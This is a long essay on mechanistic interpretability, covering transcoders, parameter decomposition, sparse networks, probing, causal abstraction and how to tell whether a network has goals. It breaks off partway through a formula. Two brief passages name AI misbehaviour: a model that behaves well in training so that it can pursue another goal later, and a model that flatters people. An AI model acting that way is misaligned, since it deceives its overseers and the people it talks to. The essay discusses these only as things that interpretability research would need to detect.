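A sparse autoencoder describes what a network has stored at one point, but not how the network computed it. A transcoder has a similar encoder, dictionary and penalty, but its decoder is trained to predict the output of a layer of neurons from that layer's input. Researchers can then replace the layer with the transcoder and trace which entries led to which. In a cross-layer transcoder, each entry can contribute to the output of several layers.

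Researchers use these to draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its nodes are the active entries, and its links show how much each entry contributed to later ones and to the model's answer. In 2025, Anthropic drew such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

A map that held for every prompt would be more useful, but superposition makes one hard to build. In the toy triangle, the effective weight from A to itself is 1 and the weight from A to B is −0.5, although B has nothing to do with A. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls accidental connections like this one interference weights. The triangle has three real weights and six interference weights, and the two kinds differ clearly in size. In language models their sizes overlap, so analysts can't just ignore the small weights. A graph for one prompt avoids much of the problem by leaving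 out inactive features.

Olah and colleagues considered separating the two kinds of connection by removing each one and checking whether the model got worse. But even ten million features have about 100 trillion possible connections between them, too many to test this way. The researchers were already training transcoders with tens of millions of features and feared they would eventually need billions. They thought interference weights might be the main obstacle to understanding a whole model through the connections between its features, and suggested tests that require less computation and had worked fairly well on toy networks.

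A transcoder might also get the right outputs by a different method from the layer it replaces. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested this on a four-layer language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They trained one transcoder per layer to preserve the model's final predictions, giving each the original model's activations. Replacing all four layers then raised the prediction loss by as little as 0.18, but the loss rose by about 3 when each transcoder instead received activations that included the earlier transcoders' errors. Transcoders trained on activations with these errors failed when given the original activations. Those trained one layer at a time were more robust, but still raised the loss by 0.56 to 0.99 when all four were used together.

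Another limit of attribution graphs is that a link shows how strongly one node influenced another on a particular prompt, but not the rule connecting them. Readers therefore can't calculate the model's answer from the graph alone, as they could from the formulas for the modular addition network. Bushnaq and colleagues admit that their own graphs also have this limit.

### Splitting the weights instead

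Both kinds of dictionary describe activations, but another approach studies the weights, which are what training changes. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training encodes a network's mechanisms in its weights, researchers should look for them there.

The first version was attribution-based parameter decomposition, which *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced. It looks for components that add up to the network's weights, only a few of which matter for any one input. Each component is as large as the whole network, so a hundred components take a hundred times the memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the pieces much smaller by splitting each weight matrix separately:

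W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_Cv_Cᵀ

Each piece measures how much of the direction v is present in its input, multiplies u by that amount, and adds the result to the output. The matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

Infinitely many sets of pieces add up to the same matrix, so the method also trains a second network to predict which pieces matter at each position in a text. It then switches off random combinations of the remaining pieces, fully or partly, and penalises any change in the original network's output. Bushnaq and colleagues' version, VPD, also searches for the combinations that would change the output most.

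They explain why this is needed with an example of cheating. Someone could make one component for each text in the training data, designed to give the right output for that text. This lookup table would pass a test that always switched off all the other components together, but it would reveal nothing about the network. It fails if the test leaves a random selection of the others on, because they disturb the output.

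Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 pieces they allowed for, and an average of 205 mattered at each position in a text. Many had recognisable roles, such as responding to the word "it" or to words like "and" and "but". Some spanned more than one of the network's obvious parts. For instance, one pair of pieces made several attention heads attend to recent words, so an analyst who studied one head at a time would have found only part of this mechanism.

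VPD seems to avoid feature splitting. When the researchers varied the number of available pieces from half the original number to four times as many, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders used nearly all the extra entries they were given. But VPD's results still depend on the random seed. The closest matches between two runs had an average similarity of about 0.5, compared with 0.81 for transcoders trained in the usual way. Transcoders trained on the model's final predictions, as VPD is, scored 0.44 or less. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions and no single correct one.

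The description is also far from exact. With only the pieces marked as important, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. Removing supposedly unimportant pieces could still change the output drastically when a longer search was used to find damaging combinations.

Olah and colleagues raise a deeper difficulty, which is that the weights of a network's mechanisms may not sum to the weights of the network. Suppose a network stores two features in opposite directions on one line, as +1 and −1, and has to double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both, but two separate mechanisms would each need a weight of 2, which sums to 4. The shared weight could be treated as a single mechanism, but this is harder to defend when features share only part of a weight. Bushnaq and colleagues saw hints of a similar problem when some of their pieces seemed to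 do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the input was positive or negative. They added a penalty to discourage this.

They also tried to use their understanding to edit the model. They found a piece that was active where the model was completing emoticons, and changed its output so that the model would put an "o" after the colon. The edit worked, but they had picked an easy case, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects.

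The post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* calls the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". The 67-million-parameter model is the largest anyone has fully decomposed with this family of methods. Earlier work decomposed a single layer of GPT-2.

### Training with mostly zero weights

Researchers can also train a network to be easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Because each neuron has few connections, the network can't easily spread a concept over many neurons.

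Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue some code. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predict code equally well overall.

One task was to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit had only nine connections. One neuron responded to any opening quotation mark, and another was positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head used the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copied the second's output to the end of the text, which determined the closing mark. But the neurons and attention channels involved had 41 connections to the rest of the model, so the circuit explains only some of what they do.

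Another circuit counted how deeply lists were nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. They tested this, and the full model made the mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a plausible label, because the researchers used the explanation to predict a failure they hadn't seen.

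They hand-picked circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day to study. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, instead sampled nonzero weights at random. They set one weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight mattered. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, restoring it only everywhere else recovered no more than 25%, and the rule worked reliably on new text.

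| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model, trained on code | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on short stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed. But the rules only describe when a weight matters. For example, a rule might show that a weight matters after words such as "called" and "shouted" without explaining what it contributes there.

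Sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues doubted that they would ever match the best ordinary models. They could not scale sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters without losing interpretability. An analyst who receives someone else's network also can't retrain it to be sparse. In preliminary work, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with translators between their activations, hoping to use the sparse model as a readable substitute for the ordinary one.

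### Black and white, or mine and theirs

Whichever units an analyst uses, someone still has to interpret them. For example, automatic labels for VPD missed that two of the pieces tended to be active just after the first word of a text, because the labels were based on the meaning of the words instead of their position.

Othello-GPT is a well-known case in which the result depended on the choice of concept. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained this small transformer to predict the next move in Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs. The network received only lists of moves, but Li's team found that it represented the state of the board, as Leask and colleagues note. However, linear probes, which can use only a weighted sum of the activations, were poor at reading whether a square held a black disc or a white one, so the team needed more complex probes.

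Neel Nanda later found that linear probes worked very well for a slightly different question: does the disc belong to the player about to move, or to the opponent? In other words, the network represented discs as "mine" and "theirs". A simplified version shows why the first question was so much harder. Suppose the network stores 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and also stores whose turn it is:

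| Disc | Player to move | Turn value | Disc value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 1 | 1 |
| Black | White | −1 | −1 |
| White | Black | 1 | −1 |
| White | White | −1 | 1 |

To identify black discs, a linear probe would have to give the first two rows a higher score than the last two. But each column of values sums to zero over the first two rows and over the last two. Any weighted sum therefore has the same average for black discs as for white ones, so no choice of weights can separate them. The product of the two values would separate them, since it is 1 for every black disc and −1 for every white one, but a linear probe can't multiply its inputs together.

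If the analysts had tried only the labels "black" and "white", they could easily have concluded that the network had no simple representation of the board. Those labels are natural for a spectator, but "mine" and "theirs" are more convenient for choosing a move. A legal move in Othello traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. That rule is the same on every turn when the discs are labelled "mine" and "theirs", whereas with black and white the network would need a separate version for each player.

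## Checking a high-level description

Linear probes could recover "mine" and "theirs" from Othello-GPT, but this alone doesn't show that the network uses those labels to choose a move. An invented network that adds three numbers, a, b and c, shows how a probe can mislead. The three units in its middle layer hold a + b, a, and b + c. The output unit adds the second and third and gives the first a weight of zero, so the unit that holds a + b has no effect on the answer. A probe would still recover a + b perfectly, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that the network adds a and b first and then adds c.

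### Information that a network doesn't use

Real networks also carry information that their task doesn't require. In experiments with artificial data, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could recover a property well above chance even when it was random noise with respect to the task. Even a simple linear probe can find information that a model doesn't use, as it does with a + b in the invented network. This is a counterexample to a common belief, described in the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), that simple linear probes reveal what a model uses and only complex probes are likely to find things it doesn't.

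Language models can contain the right answer while giving a wrong one. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer recovered the right answer in 74% of the trials where the model had answered wrongly, compared with about 2% for guessing.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how far a probe and a model rely on the same things. They showed the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct true and false statements and told it to answer incorrectly. They then ranked the 16,384 entries of a sparse autoencoder, first by how closely each lined up with the direction of an existing probe for whether a statement is true, and then by how much a small change to each shifted the model between "True" and "False". Only 12 entries were in the top 100 of both rankings.

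Removing 16 entries that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer for 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it for 27%. Removing entries that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6% of answers, and removing random entries changed 1%. The difference was smaller, at 12% against 8.5%, when the rankings came from half the statements and the effects were measured on the other half. Nearly all the changes were from "True" to "False", whether or not "False" was correct. So the shared entries affect the answer, but removing them didn't make the model more truthful.

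### Swapping a value between two runs

An analyst who thinks a network first computes S = a + b can test the whole description by intervening on the network. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) explains this method with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose the analyst has found a unit that seems to hold S.

1. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the unit's value. According to the description, this value stands for S = 9.
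2. Run the network on (1, 2, 3), but replace the unit's value with the recorded one.
3. Make the same change in the description. S is now 9 and c is still 3, so the output should be 9 + 3 = 12.

If the network outputs 12, the description passes this test. If it still outputs 6, the unit doesn't do what the analyst thought. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention, with (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 6) as the source. The analyst doesn't need to know whether the unit encodes 9 as 0.37, −20 or some other number, because the swap copies the unit's value directly from the source run.

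A few more swaps show that one isn't enough. The fifth column is for a network whose output unit adds S and c, and the last column is for the invented network that ignores its a + b unit.

| Base | Source | S inserted | Predicted output | Network that uses S | Network that ignores S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | 9 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| (1, 2, 3) | (0, 3, 8) | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| (4, 5, 6) | (1, 2, 3) | 3 | 9 | 9 | 15 |
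| (2, 2, 2) | (7, 1, 0) | 8 | 10 | 10 | 6 |

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the description give the same output:

accuracy = matching swaps / all swaps tried

The measure is 100% for the first network and 25% for the second, which matches once only because 0 + 3 happens to equal 1 + 2. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and the measure equals ordinary accuracy. Inputs from 0 to 9 give 1,000 possible triples and a million pairs of triples, so researchers usually test a random sample for anything larger. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) trains GPT-2 small, a language model, to add three numbers and uses the measure to test descriptions with different partial sums.

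### The general definition

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give the general condition that these swaps are testing. In simplified notation, it is:

τ(run(N, i)) = run(D, ω(i))

N is the network, D is the high-level description, and i is an intervention on the network. The map τ translates the network's activations into values of the description's variables, and ω translates i into an intervention on the description. For the left side, the analyst intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. For the right side, the analyst translates the intervention and runs the description with it. In the example, both sides give S = 9, c = 3 and an output of 12. If the two sides agree for every intervention that ω covers, the description is a causal abstraction of the network.

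*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation alone doesn't require each variable to correspond to particular units in the network. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, assigns each variable its own group of units. The groups don't overlap, and some units can be left out.

Networks often spread variables over shared units, so the analyst can change coordinates before swapping a variable. Suppose two units together encode x₁ and x₂ along axes tilted by 20 degrees. The pair (1, 0) then appears as (0.94, −0.34), and neither unit holds either variable by itself. The analyst can rotate the activations back by 20 degrees, swap x₁ alone, and rotate them forward before the network continues.

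Rotating a network's activations can reveal an algorithm that would otherwise be missed. In the hierarchical equality task, the input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes an earlier study that couldn't match this algorithm to groups of neurons in a trained network, but could match it after rotating the activations.

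### Thousands of explanations for one tiny network

More than one description of the same network may get a perfect score. Suppose the middle layer of an adding network only copies a, b and c into three units, and the output unit adds all three. An analyst can treat the first two units together as S = a + b. Running the network on (1, 2, 3) with those two units set to their values from (4, 5, 6) gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, as predicted. Another analyst can treat the last two units as T = b + c, and the same swap with those units gives 1 + 5 + 6 = 12, also as predicted. Both descriptions predict the output correctly for every pair of inputs, yet the network has no separate step that computes either partial sum.

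Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such rivals in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed as "either, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and these use different intermediate values.

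They searched in both ways that researchers use in practice. They started one search from the network, listing every circuit that still computed XOR perfectly when run alone, and then every consistent way to label its neurons as logic gates. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 labellings each, or 45,543 explanations in total. They started the other search from two candidate algorithms, looking for places in the network where each would have an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. They found 159 such places, including some for each algorithm.

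The numbers are large partly because an analyst has to decide which activations count as "on". A neuron's activation might be 0 when neither input is 1, 0.5 when one of them is, and 1 when both are. If activations above 0.25 count as "on", the neuron computes "or". If the boundary is 0.75 instead, it computes "and". In one of the circuits that Méloux and colleagues list in full, a neuron fits "or" with a boundary of 0.777 and "the first but not the second" with a boundary of 0.987.

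The search was repeated on networks trained to compute various logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had only one explanation under the first method, and fewer than 2% did under the second. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

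These totals overstate the problem somewhat, because two circuits count as different explanations even if they differ by a single connection. XOR also has only four possible inputs, which leaves very little evidence for ruling out explanations. Networks trained on several gates at once had fewer explanations, though the decline stopped at about four gates. But neither the counting method nor the small number of inputs accounts for the two different algorithms that both scored 100%.

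Researchers have since looked for the same thing in language models, with mixed results:

- *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that changing the mix of inputs, while keeping the task the same, led to different circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits were interchangeable, in that they did the same job.
- *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make either way. The resulting circuits were not interchangeable, which matters if a company wants to give a regulator one of them as evidence.
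- *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of models. Alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

Finding several interchangeable circuits is a fairly mild problem, since an analyst can use any of them to predict the model's behavior. If the circuits aren't interchangeable, different analysts can reach different predictions about the same model.

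The size of a circuit's components matters too. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of large components stay much the same across inputs, but also across unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single neurons differ between tasks, but they also vary between inputs within the same task.

### Maps that do the work themselves

The rotation in the earlier example was a modest change of coordinates, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map, however complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that satisfies five conditions:

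- Someone could list the possible inputs one by one, as with texts.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- At every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly speaking, if a layer still contains all the information about the input, a complicated enough map can recover the input and calculate whatever the algorithm requires at that step. It can then produce activations that make the rest of the network give the required output. To do this, the map has to contain perfect information about how the network behaves.

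The second condition matters because losing information can rule out the rival description. Suppose the middle layer of an adding network holds only c and the sum S = a + b. The inputs (4, 5, 6) and (5, 4, 6) then produce the same activations, S = 9 and c = 6, although b + c is 11 in the first case and 10 in the second, so no map can recover b + c from that layer. Sutter and colleagues argue that language models lose almost no information. They proved that transformers with random weights almost certainly lose none, if one ignores rounding.

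A proof that a map exists doesn't mean anyone can find it, so they also trained maps. Their first experiment used a three-layer network with 16 units per layer on the hierarchical equality task, with each object given as four numbers. They compared maps that left the neurons unchanged, linear maps, and complicated maps made from a reversible ten-layer network. The linear maps did much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, which would normally suggest where the network makes its comparisons. With the complicated maps, this pattern disappeared, and two of the three algorithms they tried scored close to 100% at every layer.

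The third algorithm copies the first object and does everything else in one step. It scored about 50% with every kind of map, no better than guessing, perhaps because even the complicated map was too small. This is the only algorithm for which the maps couldn't be learned, although Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote that this was true of all the maps in the study. The algorithm that compares both pairs scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

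The second experiment used language models from the Pythia family and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is Juana. The proposed algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear and then uses it to choose between them. On the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% at every stage of training, including before training began. The model didn't start answering correctly until about step 3,000. Two smaller models, with 31 million and 70 million parameters, never learned the task, but Sutter and colleagues could still match them to the algorithm, more accurately before training than after.

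The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes that the network solves the task. An untrained model can't work out who received the mango, so the maps must have been supplying the algorithm. These maps resemble the dictionaries that got good scores on Heap and colleagues' random networks. There is also direct evidence that the maps memorise, since one trained on sentences with one set of names scored poorly on sentences with another.

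### Does a rock run every program?

Philosophers had a similar argument decades earlier about whether a rock implements every computation. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that any ordinary physical object goes through the states of any finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states. Suppose the automaton goes from state A to state B and back to A. A rock's atoms are always moving, so its condition differs at each of three moments. If an observer defines "A" as the first condition or the third, and "B" as the second, the rock has gone through A, B and A. John Searle made a similar claim about programs, which *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) quotes as holding for any "sufficiently complex (physical) object".

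David Chalmers replied in 1996 that going through the right sequence once isn't enough. An adding machine that correctly adds (1, 2, 3) would also have given the right answer if someone had entered (4, 5, 6). The observer's definitions cover only what the rock actually did, so they don't specify what it would have done in another state. Chalmers also required the system to have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the computation and affect one another in the same way.

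The interchange intervention tests almost exactly this requirement, because it checks on a real system what would have happened if S had been 9. Putnam's rock would fail, because nobody defined a state for the swap to produce. But there was already a reply to Chalmers's argument. As *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) summarises it, someone who is free to define states arbitrarily can match even the full set of "what if" conditions. Sutter and colleagues proved a similar result about neural networks, though they don't discuss the earlier dispute. Geiger and colleagues connected the two and called the theorem an even stronger argument of this kind.

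They are willing to accept its conclusion. They think it is reasonable to say that a network implements an algorithm, at least in a minimal sense, if a map gives perfect control over the network in terms of that algorithm. But they don't think that all such claims are explanatory. The problem is then to decide which of the descriptions that pass are good explanations.

### Choosing between descriptions that pass

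The most common restriction allows only simple maps, usually linear ones. The Pythia results partly support this, because the linear maps' scores rose roughly as the model learned the task. A linear map also finds only what the next layer could easily use, since that layer starts by taking weighted sums. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) further limits how much a linear map can stretch its input, so it can't magnify a weak signal until it looks like a variable.

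Nobody has shown that networks must store variables linearly. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences don't, although Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable stored nonlinearly in a large language model trained in the usual way. Sutter and colleagues found the linear results suggestive but couldn't give a formal reason to prefer them. Their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even linear maps may have supplied part of the answer. Using a simple map also doesn't guarantee that only one description will fit. In the network that copies a, b and c, both partial sums fit without any change of coordinates.

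A second proposal is to choose the shortest total description, counting the algorithm, the map and a list of the cases they get wrong. This would handle the untrained models well, because a map that contains the whole algorithm is long. It would also select "add all three numbers" over either partial sum in the copying network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, similarly connect understanding with compression, but point out that a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand.

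Several descriptions may tie for shortest, and which description is shortest can depend on the language used to write them. Some algorithms are shorter in a language with a single symbol for XOR than in one where XOR has to be built from "and", "or" and "not". Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the smallest circuits still left more than one explanation, and they doubted that an explanation should be rejected because it used one more neuron than a completely different one.

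Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the true explanation of a network is its own internal steps. In their view, a good explanation has to match the activations at each layer as well as the final output. This excludes explanations that reach the right output by different steps. However, comparing an explanation's steps with the activations requires a map between them, and this standard doesn't settle which maps to allow.

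Others say an explanation only has to be useful, for example for controlling the network. Méloux and colleagues discuss a dispute in which critics said interventions found by a search could work through pathways the network doesn't normally use. Defenders replied, among other things, that the interventions still let researchers predict and control the model. That is a reasonable answer for an engineer, who could use either partial sum to make the copying network output 12. But control is weak evidence of how the network normally works, because a complicated enough map can give control over a network that has learned nothing.

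Geiger and colleagues judge a high-level description mainly by whether it predicts new cases. Suppose a child sees two shapes and two faces, and can say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both don't. If the child really compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. Geiger and colleagues also cite a study in which language models had to say whether a price lay between two numbers. Using linear maps to locate the relevant variables helped the researchers predict which variations of the question the models would get right, such as those with prices in Turkish lira. Gao and colleagues provided the same kind of evidence when they correctly predicted that long lists would cause errors in their bracket-counting circuit.

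Testing on new inputs is probably the best single check, since it exposed the map that had memorised names. It can't separate descriptions that agree on every input, and with XOR there are no new inputs to try. The inputs tested must also cover a wide enough range. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* points out that an abstraction can be exact on the inputs considered and give wrong predictions beyond them. If an adding network never outputs more than 20, the description "it adds a, b and c" will pass every swap on numbers from 0 to 6, because the largest total is 18, but it will be wrong for any total above 20.

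## What makes a description a goal

Suppose every swap an analyst tries confirms that a Breakout network predicts where the ball will land and moves the paddle there. This description covers the network's variables and algorithm, but it doesn't establish whether the network is trying to clear the wall, keep the ball in play, or do anything at all. People disagree about what evidence would establish this, mostly because they disagree about whether a goal has to be something inside the system.

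### Useful predictions or internal criteria

One way to explain a system is physically, from its construction and the laws of physics. Another is to treat it as a rational agent that acts on beliefs and desires, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. In his view, a system has a goal if treating it as having one predicts its behaviour well. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps people anticipate what bears will do as the climate changes, even if nobody finds that belief in the bear's brain.

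*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's cases. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground leaves its parabolic path unexplained, so physics explains the fall better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because its heating rule is about as simple as the goal of keeping the room close to the setting. The third case is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A mechanical description of this network is mostly a long list of arbitrary-looking weights, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

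Other researchers look for a goal in the system's internal mechanism. *High-level interpretability* (Colognese and Jozdien, 2023) defines an objective as the criterion that this mechanism uses to select actions that lead to the system's target outcome. In a chess program, the criterion is the function that scores positions, and in a thermostat it is the stored target temperature. By this definition, the thermostat clearly has an objective, but the AlphaGo network might not, because it could match patterns on the board to good moves without representing winning.

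Dennett's test is much easier to apply, since it needs only behaviour. But Colognese and Jozdien worry that a model could behave well during training in order to pursue something else later. An observer who had seen only the training would then predict the model's behaviour very well until the model started pursuing its other goal.

### Beliefs and desires as well as concepts

Suppose an analyst finds that the features for "kill" and "humans" are both active in a language model. The model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Chalmers (2025) uses this example in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* to argue that finding concepts isn't enough. Even a complete proposition doesn't show whether the model has a goal, because a model that represents a war could believe that one has started or have one as its goal. Chalmers wants interpretability researchers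 to identify propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or supposing something to be the case.

The ideal tool would keep a log of these attitudes as the system runs. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that moving the queen to a certain square will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. Chalmers traces the idea to the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to "solve for the rest", namely his beliefs, desires and meanings. An analyst can have nearly that much information about a neural network, though nobody has it about a person.

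Philosophers have two main ideas about what makes an internal state represent something. The first is based on information, so a state represents cats if it reliably occurs when cats are present. Probes mainly test for this. The second is based on use, so a state represents cats if it causes behaviour directed at cats, which interventions can test.

Probes are hard to apply to goals. Researchers can label the discs in Othello positions, but to train a probe for a goal, they would already need to know when the model had that goal. Sparse autoencoders don't need such labels, but Chalmers points out that published results mostly show concepts, and it isn't clear that they show attitudes. For example, one feature found in Claude 3 Sonnet is active when the model flatters someone. The model could have the goal of flattering, but it could also flatter people without having that goal, or even the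 concept of flattery.

Goals are better defined by how they guide action. A common rule is that an outcome is a system's goal if the system acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true. This rule defines goals in terms of beliefs, so an analyst has to infer both together. If a Breakout network sends the paddle to the wrong place, its goal may be to miss the ball, or it may have a false belief about where the ball is going.

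A machine's goals may depend partly on its surroundings. In a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam, a distant planet has a liquid that looks just like water but is chemically different. When people there say "water", they mean their own liquid, even if their brains are in the same state as ours. If this is right, two identical networks in different surroundings could have different beliefs and goals, much as the same bytes could describe Ann as a patient or a tenant. Chalmers suggests giving the analyst facts about the surroundings where possible, and otherwise using descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here".

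Chalmers argues that, even if AI systems have no minds and so can't want anything, researchers can use a weaker notion of a goal that doesn't require a mind. He says that even a thermostat plausibly has a goal in this sense.

### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They compare two kinds of explanation for a system's actions. A device follows a rule that maps inputs to outputs, while an agent chooses actions to achieve some goal. If both kinds are equally likely at the start, then:

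P(agent | actions) = A / (A + D)

A is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the agents under consideration, and D is the same average for devices.

They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses its next move by a rule, based on what is directly in front of it and which way it last moved. These inputs have 24 combinations, and a rule assigns one of four moves to each, so there are about 280 trillion possible rules. An agent tries to reach one of the balloons and takes a best available step, except for occasional errors. The researchers chose the triangle's paths, and the odds below follow from the probabilities they report.

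| Path | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | Device | At least 30 million to 1 |
| Straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Random moves | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The slow route is strong evidence of an agent because that balloon is hard to reach, and a simple rule would be unlikely to reach it by chance.

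The answer depends heavily on which explanations are considered. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. When Orseau and colleagues considered only agents with a single fixed goal, a device explained the movement better. When they allowed agents to change goals occasionally, an agent explained it far better. The only goals they considered were balloons, which left out the possibility that the triangle that turned at walls wanted to avoid them.

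### Testing whether a system would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water very effectively, but it isn't an agent by this definition because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues object that a method like Orseau and colleagues' could mistake the rock for an agent, because it considers only what a system actually does.

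In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The experimenter can then change the location of the cheese or the effect of the ice:

| Cheese on the right | Mouse ends up where it chose | Chance of cheese if it goes right | If it goes left |
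|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 70% | 30% |
| 10% | 75% | 30% | 70% |
| 90% | 25% | 30% | 70% |

A mouse that wants cheese and has had time to learn about the change will go right in the first case and left in the other two. A mouse that just has a habit of going right won't adapt.

A further experiment distinguishes ends from means. Suppose the experimenter makes cheese equally likely wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse now has no reason to adjust to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese.

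This test gives some odd-looking results. A thermostat isn't an agent, because it would go on switching on the device in a cold room even if someone had replaced the heater with a cooler. The thermostat and its design process together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Most networks trained by reinforcement learning also fail the test once training has fixed their weights, while the training process passes. Kundu's network, for example, would presumably keep sending the paddle the wrong way if someone reversed the controls in Breakout. Kenton and colleagues accept this result and say that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. This is a problem for an analyst who has only the weights, because the part of the system that would adapt is missing.

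### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, return to prediction and ask how much a proposed goal helps. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), starts with a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome. For a single decision, the prediction that an action a will follow in situation s is:

p(a | s) = exp(βU(a, s)) / Σ exp(βU(a′, s))

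The sum is over all the available actions a′, and U(a, s) is the average utility of taking a in s. The number β sets how competently the system pursues U. At zero, all actions are equally likely, and as β rises the best action becomes almost certain. Among all the ways of behaving that achieve a given average utility, this formula gives the most random one, so it assumes nothing about the system beyond how well it does. MEG is then:

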